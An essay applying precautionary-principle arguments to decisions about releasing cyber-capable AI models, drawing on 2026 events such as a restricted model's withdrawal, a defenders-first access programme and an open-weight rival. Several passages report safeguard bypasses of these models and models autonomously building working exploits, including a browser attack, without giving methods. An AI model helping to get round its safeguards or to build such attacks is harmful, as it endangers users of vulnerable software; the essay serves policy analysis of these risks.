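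Catastrophes are as easy to invent for a remedy as for the activity it restricts. Burning fossil fuels might end in human extinction, but cutting their use might cause an economic collapse, then a nuclear war, then extinction. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay, quotes Manson's conclusion that a possible catastrophe can't compel anyone to adopt a remedy unless they also know the remedy won't lead to a catastrophe.

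An AI model might help someone start a pandemic. It might also be the only tool that could design a vaccine in time for a worse pandemic. Anyone can add to this list without doing any research, so a precautionary rule that applies to bare possibilities is useless for a release decision. Requiring some evidence removes the invented catastrophes on both sides, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's objection, because his examples have evidence on both sides.

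### Releasing and withholding

The release example is one of these cases. General release loses 100 in the harmful state, and withholding loses 80 in the overtaken state. Both states are credible, so a rule that forbids any option with a credible loss of 50 or more excludes both.

If the developer considers only releasing or not releasing, the rule forbids both. It permits defenders-first release, because the worst payoff of that option is −30. But a stricter rule, against any credible loss of 25 or more, forbids that option too. Whether precaution forbids every option therefore depends on the threshold for serious harm and the number of options the developer has considered, and Sunstein's argument is strongest when both are low.

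### Why withholding looks safe

People who invoke the precautionary principle rarely feel paralysed. In *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) explains that the principle guides them only because they wear "blinders" and consider some dangers but not others. He attributes the blinders to several habits of thought, most of which also make withholding a model look safer than it is.

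Loss aversion is the habit of disliking a loss more than one likes an equal gain. It makes people worry more about a change for the worse than about an improvement that never arrives. If criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital, the public sees a loss, but it sees only an ordinary attack when they shut down a hospital that an unreleased model could have protected, although the patients there are no better off.

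People also judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Investigators may be able to trace an attack to a released model, but nobody can identify the particular attack that a withheld model would have stopped. Sunstein adds that people often see nature as benign and new technology as the source of danger. The equivalent in a release decision is to treat the present situation as safe, but in the overtaken state that situation is about to end whatever the developer does. People who overlook this also show what Sunstein calls system neglect, because they forget that a restriction changes what everyone else does.

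Comparing precaution to insurance can mislead for a similar reason. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average. Withholding resembles the certain $20 loss only if it protects against a larger one. In the example, the developer gives up the 60 points of the favourable state by withholding and still faces a possible loss of 80.

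Interest groups can exploit the precautionary principle. Sunstein mentions European farmers who invoked precaution against American competitors that grew genetically modified crops. A company that sells access to a closed model has a similar motive to stress the dangers of open weights.

People also notice the harms of release first because many judge those who cause harm more severely than those who allow it, and this judgment may not be a mistake. A developer whose model helps an attacker can expect more blame than one whose unreleased model would have stopped the attack. Whether this difference can support a rule is both a moral and a psychological question.

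### Steel's two tests

Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the principle can avoid paralysis if people match the precaution to the threat. Others had already appealed to proportionality, but Steel found their accounts too vague to answer Sunstein's objection. Even a mild precaution can have dangerous side effects, so pointing out that precaution doesn't always mean a ban isn't enough.

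Steel therefore replaces proportionality with two more exact requirements:

- **Consistency.** The version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution.
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly.

Climate change shows how the tests work. Steel argues that it could make many millions of people suffer severely, while an effective carbon tax would reduce the world's output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. He considers only climate change a possible catastrophe, so a version of the principle that restricts potentially catastrophic activities can support the tax without also forbidding it. The tests also limit what people can justify as a precaution. Steel's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If every version of the principle that recommended the war as a precaution would also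 have recommended against it, the principle can't justify the war.

To apply the tests to the release example, suppose the developer's safety target is to avoid any credible loss of 50 or more. General release misses this target, so the developer needs a precaution. The table compares withholding, defenders-first release, and general release with classifiers that block misuse. For each precaution, it shows how much benefit the developer gives up in the favourable state, compared with general release.

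| Precaution | Worst payoff | Consistent? | Benefit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | −80 | No | 60 |
| Release with classifiers | −40 | Yes | 10 |
| Defenders first | −30 | Yes | 30 |

Withholding fails the consistency test because the rule that recommends it also forbids it. The other two options pass it, and the efficiency test then favours the classifiers because they give up only 10 points. Maximin and minimax regret would both instead choose defenders-first release from the same list. Steel's tests require no further protection once the developer has met its target.

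The result depends on the loss limit. At a limit of 35, the classifiers fail and only defenders-first release passes. At 90, withholding becomes consistent but fails the efficiency test because it is still the most burdensome precaution. Withholding therefore doesn't win at any limit in this example. Without a close rival, the loss of 80 would no longer be credible, and withholding could win if the classifiers and the vetting of defenders both failed. A short pause to repair the classifiers could pass for the same reason, if no rival was likely to launch during the pause.

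Steel's rule against paralysis by uncertainty also applies to comparing costs, so a developer couldn't put off every safeguard while it worked out which was cheapest.

The tests depend on judgements that the numbers don't show. Reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson asks what makes something a health or economic catastrophe, and how anyone could compare the two. A developer would face the same questions if releasing a model endangered hospitals and withholding it endangered thousands of small businesses. Manson also objects that Steel wants precaution to guide the scientific research, the choice of rule and the final decision, which could count the same harm two or three times. A developer would count a harm twice if it raised its estimate of offensive uplift to be careful and then set a low limit for the same reason.

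### Raising the standard of evidence

With a limit of 25, all three precautions in the table fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Steel's procedure as fixing the safety target, then looking for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent rule. Other defenders of precaution also suggest a higher standard of evidence, though usually a fixed one.

Steel points out that a fixed standard fails whenever the side effects of the precaution meet it too. In the example, a fixed standard can also fail by excluding the danger that made the developer cautious in the first place. The developer's best estimate is 0.10 for the harmful state and 0.2 for the overtaken state. If the rule ignores any state with a probability below 0.15, it avoids the contradiction by ignoring the harmful state. It then allows both defenders-first release and general release, which do their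 worst in that state, and forbids only withholding.

A higher standard of evidence is useful when one danger is well supported and the other is speculative. When both are credible, it would usually be better to accept a less ambitious safety target and keep considering both dangers.

Another suggestion is to apply precaution only to the danger that prompted the decision. On this view, when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics as a precaution against infection, the evolution of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel rejects this because there is no good reason to disregard a plausible and serious side effect. A rule for AI releases that covered only attackers would avoid paralysis in the same way, by leaving out defenders.

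### Only irreversible harm

A narrower principle would apply only to harm that nobody can undo, which seems to favour caution about open weights.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one option is irreversible and people may learn more later, they should place extra value on options that keep their choices open. Suppose that publishing a model's weights has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 60 and a 20% chance of a loss of 100, for an expected value of 28. Running the model as a closely controlled service for a few months first would reduce the benefit by 10. If the developer learns in that time which case it is in, and publishes only in the good one, the expected value is 0.8 × 50 = 40. If it learns nothing and publishes anyway, the expected value is only 20. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to wait only when waiting is informative.

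But inaction can be irreversible too. Greenhouse gases keep accumulating while governments wait for better evidence, and if a patient dies because a hospital's systems were down, the death is permanent whether the developer released its model or withheld it. The term "irreversible" is also unclear. In his review, Manson notes that Steel seems to use it for damage that takes a long time to repair, and asks how long is too long. A developer can't recall downloaded weights, but the danger from them may fade within a year or two if people patch the flaws that the model can find.

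### The developer with the only defensive tool

The remaining reply relies on the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. If developers are more responsible for the harms they enable than for those they fail to prevent, the dangers of release count for more than the dangers of withholding.

Steel thinks this fails as a defence of regulation. A government that bans something is acting, so it does any harm that results from the ban. Its reason for the ban, protecting the public, is a duty to help. The moral difference between doing harm and failing to help would then count against the ban. The same applies to a regulator that forbids an AI release and leaves hospitals exposed.

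A private developer is in a different position, because withholding its own model is a failure to act. Even so, the contrast between releasing and withholding is weaker than the one between murdering someone and failing to rescue them, because a developer that releases a model makes attacks easier for criminals but doesn't carry them out.

The decision can depend on how much worse it is to enable an attack than to fail to prevent one. Suppose a developer has the only tool that can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and that releasing it would enable 20 attacks and prevent 60 similar ones. If enabled attacks count double, the comparison is 40 to 60 and the developer should still release the tool. It should withhold the tool only if it counts an enabled attack as more than three times as bad as one it fails to prevent. If several other companies offered similar tools, the release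 might prevent only 10 attacks while still enabling 20, and withholding would then be better even with equal weights.

The duty to help is also stronger when nobody else can. A passer-by with the only rope on the beach can't leave a drowning swimmer to somebody else. The developer's position is harder, because releasing the tool could endanger others, while throwing a rope to one swimmer doesn't. But helping the hospitals need not mean giving the tool to everyone. The developer could run the tool itself and send the hospitals the fixes, or give access to people it trusts. If it does neither, it can't excuse itself by saying it merely failed to prevent the attacks. That excuse would be weaker still if hospitals already relied on the tool and the developer cut them off, since taking away a protection looks much more like doing harm.

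Counting allowed harms at half weight removes the contradiction in withholding in the release example, because the loss from withholding falls from 80 to 40, which is within the limit of 50. Withholding still fails on efficiency, because it gives up more benefit than either alternative, even if the developer also halves all the missed benefits. A moral difference between enabling and allowing harm can therefore make withholding permissible without making it the best precaution.

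### The US government's choice in 2024

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, faced this problem when it had to advise on whether the government should restrict open-weight models. NTIA's *Open Model Weights Report* found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

NTIA was uncertain about both the risks and the benefits of open weights. In the chapter of its report titled *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, it asked whether open weights help cyberattacks more than they help research on cyber defence, and concluded that models were changing too quickly for anyone to say. It expected openness to increase both the benefits and the risks, because more people would find new uses for the models.

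NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring the risks without restricting the open models then available. The government would collect and evaluate evidence, act if necessary, and keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later. A comment to the agency from Johns Hopkins took a similar position on models with dangerous biological abilities. It advised the government not to impose export controls yet, but argued that the danger was grave enough to justify preparing them.

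Monitoring is inexpensive, and it avoids Sunstein's paralysis because it takes nothing away from defenders. It reduces the danger only if warning signs appear in weaker models before someone publishes the weights of a dangerous one, and if the government can notice those signs and respond quickly. NTIA admitted that the government didn't yet have this capacity for many of the risks. Without it, monitoring offers no more protection than general release.

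The policy changed within a year. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order under which NTIA had written the report. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then encouraged developers to release open-weight models. It kept some of the monitoring by asking a centre in the Department of Commerce to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. If evaluators find a serious danger, the government could still restrict the next open model, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

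## What defenders lose when a model is withheld

In 2024 a US agency advised against restricting open-weight models. In June 2026 the government restricted two closed models, and many security specialists protested that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers. Two months later a rival open-weight model with strong hacking skills came out, which tested some of each side's assumptions.

### The June 2026 directive

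In April 2026 Anthropic began giving vetted defenders access to its Mythos Preview model through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released Fable 5 to the general public with strict safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, which could carry out more of an attack by itself, but only to vetted users.

Within days, Amazon had reported a bypass of the safeguards, and the government had issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic took both offline on 12 June to comply, according to *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast. The government cited a potential security issue, which Anthropic said didn't justify the order. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, the reported triggers were worries about Chinese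 access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. As a result, American hospitals, banks and software companies also lost access.

### The security leaders' letter

By that Sunday, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had organised an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. It had 42 signatures when iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* covered it, and nearly 150 within days. The signatories included executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia.

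They accepted that the models could find software flaws and write working exploits, but argued that this was not unusual. Many of them used other models for the same work every day, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. They estimated that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and thought it likely that the Chinese government had private tools better than anything published. On this view, when Anthropic switches off its models, it deprives defenders of their best tools and barely hinders attackers.

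The letter's two main claims weaken each other. If the other models are comparable, defenders can switch to them and lose little, but if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are much better, withholding them also deprives attackers who might have got hold of them. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, a June article from Axios (2026), reported that OpenAI had just made its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. That supports the claim that similar capability existed elsewhere, but it also means some American defenders had a good substitute.

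To argue that the order does damage, the signatories need to assume that it leaves defenders with a weaker model than attackers have. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws. The best model finds 900 of them, the next best finds 800 of those 900, and defenders repair everything they find before anyone can attack it. If both sides use the same model, attackers find nothing that is still open. If attackers have the best model and defenders have only the next best, attackers can exploit 100 flaws. The letter's most important claim is therefore the one about secret Chinese tools, which is also the hardest to check.

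Real defenders don't repair everything at once, which makes the signatories' case stronger. A repair can take weeks to reach users, and a hospital that has to change tools during an audit loses time even if the new tool is nearly as good. Attackers could also keep using whatever they had before. Fable 5 may not have been popular with criminals anyway, since its safeguards were so strict that security professionals joked about them on launch day.

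Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had assessed the reported problem for Anthropic, argued that developers can't remove the ability that worried the government without making the models worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. Companies may remove it anyway if they expect to be punished for it. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Such a loss could outlast the directive, because it would affect models that companies hadn't yet built.

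### The best case for the directive

Stamos also made one of the better arguments for the other side. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported him as saying that Fable 5 could demonstrate individual flaws, but that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could build fully autonomous attacks from them. The comparison with Kimi 2.7 concerned Fable 5, so Mythos 5 may have been exceptional even if Fable 5 was not.

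Independent evidence suggests that the Mythos models were unusual. The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, counted both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month, among the largest jumps it had seen. Few models had this level of ability, but Anthropic's were not the only ones.

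A supporter of the directive could also argue that a lead of a few months is worth protecting. If Chinese models were months behind, keeping foreign users away from the best American ones would deny a foreign attacker some capability for those months. The government could also reverse the order and Anthropic could switch the service back on, whereas nobody could have recalled the model if a bypass had helped someone shut down a power grid.

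General release of Fable 5 had seemed acceptable partly because of its safeguards, so a reported bypass was relevant evidence. How much it should have counted depends on how broad it was. Anthropic had already said that no company could make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, and that it tried to make any bypass either narrow or very expensive. One narrow bypass is consistent with that aim, but a broad and cheap one would not have been.

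These arguments could justify suspending Mythos 5 briefly while specialists assessed the report, but they are much weaker for Fable 5. Nationality was also a poor criterion, since it denied access to a Canadian hospital while formally allowing it to an American criminal. The signatories disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI at all, but they agreed that any controls should come from scientific evaluation and an open process. That is a reasonable demand when the remedy is this burdensome. As in Sunstein's paralysis argument, there were credible dangers both in issuing the directive and in not issuing it, and officials would have learned more about each from a few days of testing.

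### How long does a capability stay scarce?

Both sides relied on a guess about how quickly other models would catch up. Several organisations have measured this for open-weight models, which matter most because anyone can run them without supervision.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically trained people with little security experience to ones for specialists with more than ten years of it. The second was a group of simulated company networks, where the model had to plan and carry out a whole attack. The largest simulation had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

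The best open-weight model in these tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, four days after Anthropic's shutdown. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards body NIST, reported a very similar result in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In October, Epoch AI published Barry's estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

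| Measured by | Open-weight model | Performs like | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6 to 7 months |

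AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the lag shrank on its tests. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the lag grew again, because the two organisations use different tests. Open models seem to be further behind on hacking than in other areas, since their lag on Epoch AI's general index has averaged four months since January 2026.

These figures may slightly overstate the gap, because AISI made little effort to improve the open models' performance. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, so a model that succeeded on them wouldn't necessarily succeed against a well-run bank. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

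The open models were cheaper as well. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. An attacker who can afford many attempts may not need the best model.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. A complete shutdown does the most harm by taking away those models while the preparation time runs out. If the lag is four to seven months, each month without access uses up between a seventh and a quarter of it. A week's suspension would use up little of that time, but a three-month suspension could waste most of it.

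Withholding a model might lengthen the lag, since rivals can study a released model's answers and train their own models on them. Mythos Preview is a partial test of this because only vetted users could access it, and Z.ai still announced a competitor four months later.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find flaws in software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company thought the model was capable enough to justify withholding its weights for two weeks of safety work, while selected security partners used it under controlled conditions. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this brief delay with the practice at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register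 to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and that defenders can benefit too.

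Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other evidence supports at least the part about safeguards. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open models, and Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack a browser.

Whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with the Mythos models is less clear. Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put it slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but far behind at exploiting them (54.4% to 78.0%). The security firm Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available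 model, but still behind the leaders. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag also suggests that GLM-5.3 hasn't caught up, because it matches GLM-5.3 with the models of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out.

The ability to find flaws seems to have stopped being scarce within about five months, while the ability to build complete attacks seems to have remained somewhat scarce. This is fairly good for defenders, who mostly need to find and repair flaws, but it won't last if the next open models improve as quickly as the last ones. According to a column in Lawfare, the attempt to keep such models from bad actors is unwinnable, and governments should spend their effort on better security instead.

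Events like these resemble the overtaken state in the release example. The example gives that state a probability of 0.2, which now looks low for cyber models. If h is the probability of the harmful state and o is the probability of the overtaken state, general release is worth 60 − 160h − 70o and withholding is worth −80o. General release is therefore better whenever 160h is less than 60 + 10o. Since h can't exceed 1 − o, this is true for every possible h once o passes about 0.59.

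Defenders-first release can still be better than general release. If o is 0.9 and h is 0.05, defenders-first release is worth 18, general release −11 and withholding −72. Rapid imitation is a strong argument against withholding a model from everyone, but a much weaker argument for general release on the first day.

### The Firefox study

Test scores don't directly measure the damage a model could do, so Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the resources of an unsophisticated attacker and only the information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt to attack a copy of the browser in an offline environment.

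It produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read files from the computer of anyone who merely visited a web page, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building the environment, so a first-time attacker should expect to pay more than $1,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after the researchers had spent about as much as they had on Firefox.

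GLM-5.3 used a previously unknown flaw in Firefox, which has around 200 million users, and this is good evidence that the model gives real offensive uplift. The project also helped defenders, because Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about the flaw and Mozilla fixed it in its next release. The researchers made no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. One successful project on each side can't answer that question, and nobody was attacked in this one.

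### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

By early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nothing dramatic had happened. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He agreed that there would have been more attacks and that this would have been bad, but he thought it would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends, not a sudden change. He added that people who warned about open models had in effect made a testable prediction of crippling harm and were on course to be wrong.

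A wave of disclosures of critical flaws followed, including PHP2Shell and a vulnerability in GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code. People began to call it "Black October". Emergency response teams were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident.

Lambert (2026) returned to the claim at the end of the month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, and mostly stood by it, but was nervous about it and admitted to not being a security expert. Lambert conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. The word suits people who already expected a difficult period, but understates the trouble for everyone else. Lambert also acknowledged that some AI safety researchers had sensibly described the danger as a new era of instability.

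One reply to Lambert was that the people who gave the warnings had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered that Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Wiblin was predicting the result of a particular event, so October counts against his claim to the extent that GLM-5.3 resembles Mythos Preview. A quiet autumn could hardly have contradicted Anthropic's claim, which was only about what might happen.

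Hackers' gains from an open model may be hard to see, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on a criminal's own hardware. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks such private use could change many parts of the criminal economy at once. Clem Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, takes the opposite view. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and he thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

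October's disclosures don't clearly favour either side. A disclosure means somebody found a flaw and reported it, which is what defenders with better tools would do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in July that disclosures had already risen sharply after Mythos Preview came out. But the Firefox study shows that attackers can also learn from what defenders publish. A count of disclosures therefore reflects activity by both attackers and defenders, and is weak evidence of harm. Lambert also cautions against reading much into the Binance incident, since cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

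The biggest weakness in Lambert's argument is its comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out almost five months later, after vetted defenders had used Anthropic's model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An open-weight Mythos in April would have reached attackers before any of that work. It would also have been better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits, if Z.ai's own scores are right. In the release table, the autumn arrival of a somewhat weaker model after defenders had a head start corresponds to the defenders-first payoff of 20 in the overtaken state. It is little evidence about the −80 for withholding or the −100 for general release in the harmful state.

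Lambert could reply that most organisations did little with the head start and were still fine. If so, the lack of preparation might not have mattered much in April either. Nobody knows how many of the 10,000 flaws GLM-5.3 would have found, or how many of those users had patched by August. Those two figures would help more than further argument about the word "fine".

### What one outcome can show

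Even if the comparison had been perfect, with an open-weight Mythos released in April and no disaster by October, the outcome wouldn't refute a rule for rare disasters, because such a rule doesn't imply that a disaster will happen.

Suppose three people put the chance that the release causes a disaster at 1%, 10% and 90%, and an observer at first finds their views equally credible. The table shows how much the observer should trust each view afterwards.

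| Predicted chance of disaster | Trust before | Trust after no disaster | Trust after a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 33% | 45% | 10% |
| 90% | 33% | 5% | 89% |

If no disaster follows a release, that is strong evidence against the view that disaster was 90% likely, so Lambert is right that events can embarrass people who confidently predicted one. But it barely helps distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance, which is usually the difference that matters. If a release brings a benefit of 50 when all goes well and a loss of 1,000 when it doesn't, its expected value is about 40 at a 1% chance of disaster and −55 at a 10% chance.

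More releases without a disaster would strengthen the evidence of safety, but slowly. To be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below 10%, an observer would need 29 comparable releases in a row without one. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.18, the original break-even point in the release example, would take 16. Both figures hold only if every release carries the same danger, but each new model is more capable than the last. Past releases could also still lead to a disaster, because an attacker who has found a valuable flaw may save it for years, and Stamos believes that China is stockpiling vulnerabilities.

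A disaster would have been stronger evidence, as the last column shows, but it wouldn't have proved the cautious rule right. General release had the highest expected value in the original example despite a one in ten chance of ending in the harmful state. A developer that followed the calculation and ended up there would have been unlucky without having made a bad decision. If developers kept ending up there, they should doubt the 10% estimate.

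The same limits apply to the June directive. If no foreign attacker misused Fable 5 while it was offline, officials could say that the order worked, and Stamos could say that there was never anything to prevent. This makes a restriction hard to judge by its results, so a government has good reason to state in advance what finding would lead it to lift one.

Researchers can learn more by measuring frequent outcomes than by waiting for a catastrophe. They can measure how many days pass before users install a patch, how many attacks succeed in a month, and how often defenders find a flaw before criminals exploit it. Black October produced evidence of this kind about the strain on response teams. Such evidence can improve estimates of how much damage a model does and how much a head start prevents, though it doesn't directly give the probability of a disaster.

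Even a firm finding that AI-enabled attacks are milder than people feared might not change the decision. If each attack does a quarter of the expected damage, preventing one is worth a quarter as much. When all the gains in the release table come from prevented attacks, every figure shrinks in the same proportion, so expected value, maximin and minimax regret give the same result as before. Only gains of other kinds, such as faster programming, would keep their full value and strengthen the case for release. The result could change under a rule with a fixed limit on losses, because the worst payoff of general release would improve from −100 to −25. A developer that had refused to risk a loss of 50 could then allow general release.

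## Giving defenders access first

If a developer can only release a model to everyone or to nobody, both options risk disaster. In the release example, general release can lose 100 and withholding can lose 80, so maximin selects withholding. Minimax regret also selects withholding, because its largest regret is 70 when these are the only two options, compared with 100 for general release. If defenders-first release is added as a third option, both rules select it instead.

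They switch because the two disasters are similar. In both, attackers get a powerful tool before defenders have prepared, and the only difference is whether the tool comes from the developer or a rival. Giving defenders access first reduces the damage in either case.

How much damage the head start has to prevent depends on the decision rule. The example assumes that it prevents 70% of the loss in the harmful state, cutting it from 100 to 30. Under maximin, defenders-first release is better than withholding as long as the head start prevents more than 20% of that loss. Maxmin expected utility has the same break-even point if the probability of the harmful state lies between 0.05 and 0.40 and that of the overtaken state is 0.2. Under expected value with the original probabilities, general release is better even if the head start prevents all the damage in the harmful state. Defenders-first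 release would then have an expected value of 25, against 30 for general release, because most users would still have to wait for the benefits.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and had written many working exploits without human guidance. Anthropic first gave outside access, for defensive work, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

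In June the company admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August it let business customers scan their own code with the newer Mythos 5. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't ask the model to write an attack, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

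In October Anthropic set up three tiers of access for vetted security professionals. The lowest is for defensive work, the middle one adds authorised test attacks, and the highest has the fewest safeguards and includes the existing Glasswing members. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 tasks in which the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users in the lowest tier and none for those in the middle one.

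Glasswing only partly fits the definition of defenders-first release, because Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available. The public got the more restricted Fable 5 instead, and the partners' temporary early access has since become a standing system of access tiers.

### What the partners found and fixed

According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. In October, Anthropic reported a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July.

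Mozilla has published the most detail. It fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, and notes that an attacker usually needs several flaws to get through the browser's layers of defence. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it shipped 423, and more than 100 people contributed code.

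Few open-source projects have 100 people to spare. Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself, and the totals for 2 November, from the disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026), fall steeply from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Flaws checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Flaws the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
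| Reports sent to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patches released | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the firm VulnCheck compares 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives a much lower figure of 0.6%, and calls the result a staggering failure. He counted only the fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger, and his total includes findings that nobody had reported to maintainers, so 12% is the fairer measure of how they responded. But attackers can exploit unreported flaws too. If the unchecked findings hold up as well as the checked ones, the first row of the table includes over 35,000 real flaws, and maintainers have fixed fewer than 2% of them.

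Some of the reports may be invalid. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the story, but anyone can check the curl figures.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the low count could equally mean that the head start worked, since defenders knew about these flaws first.

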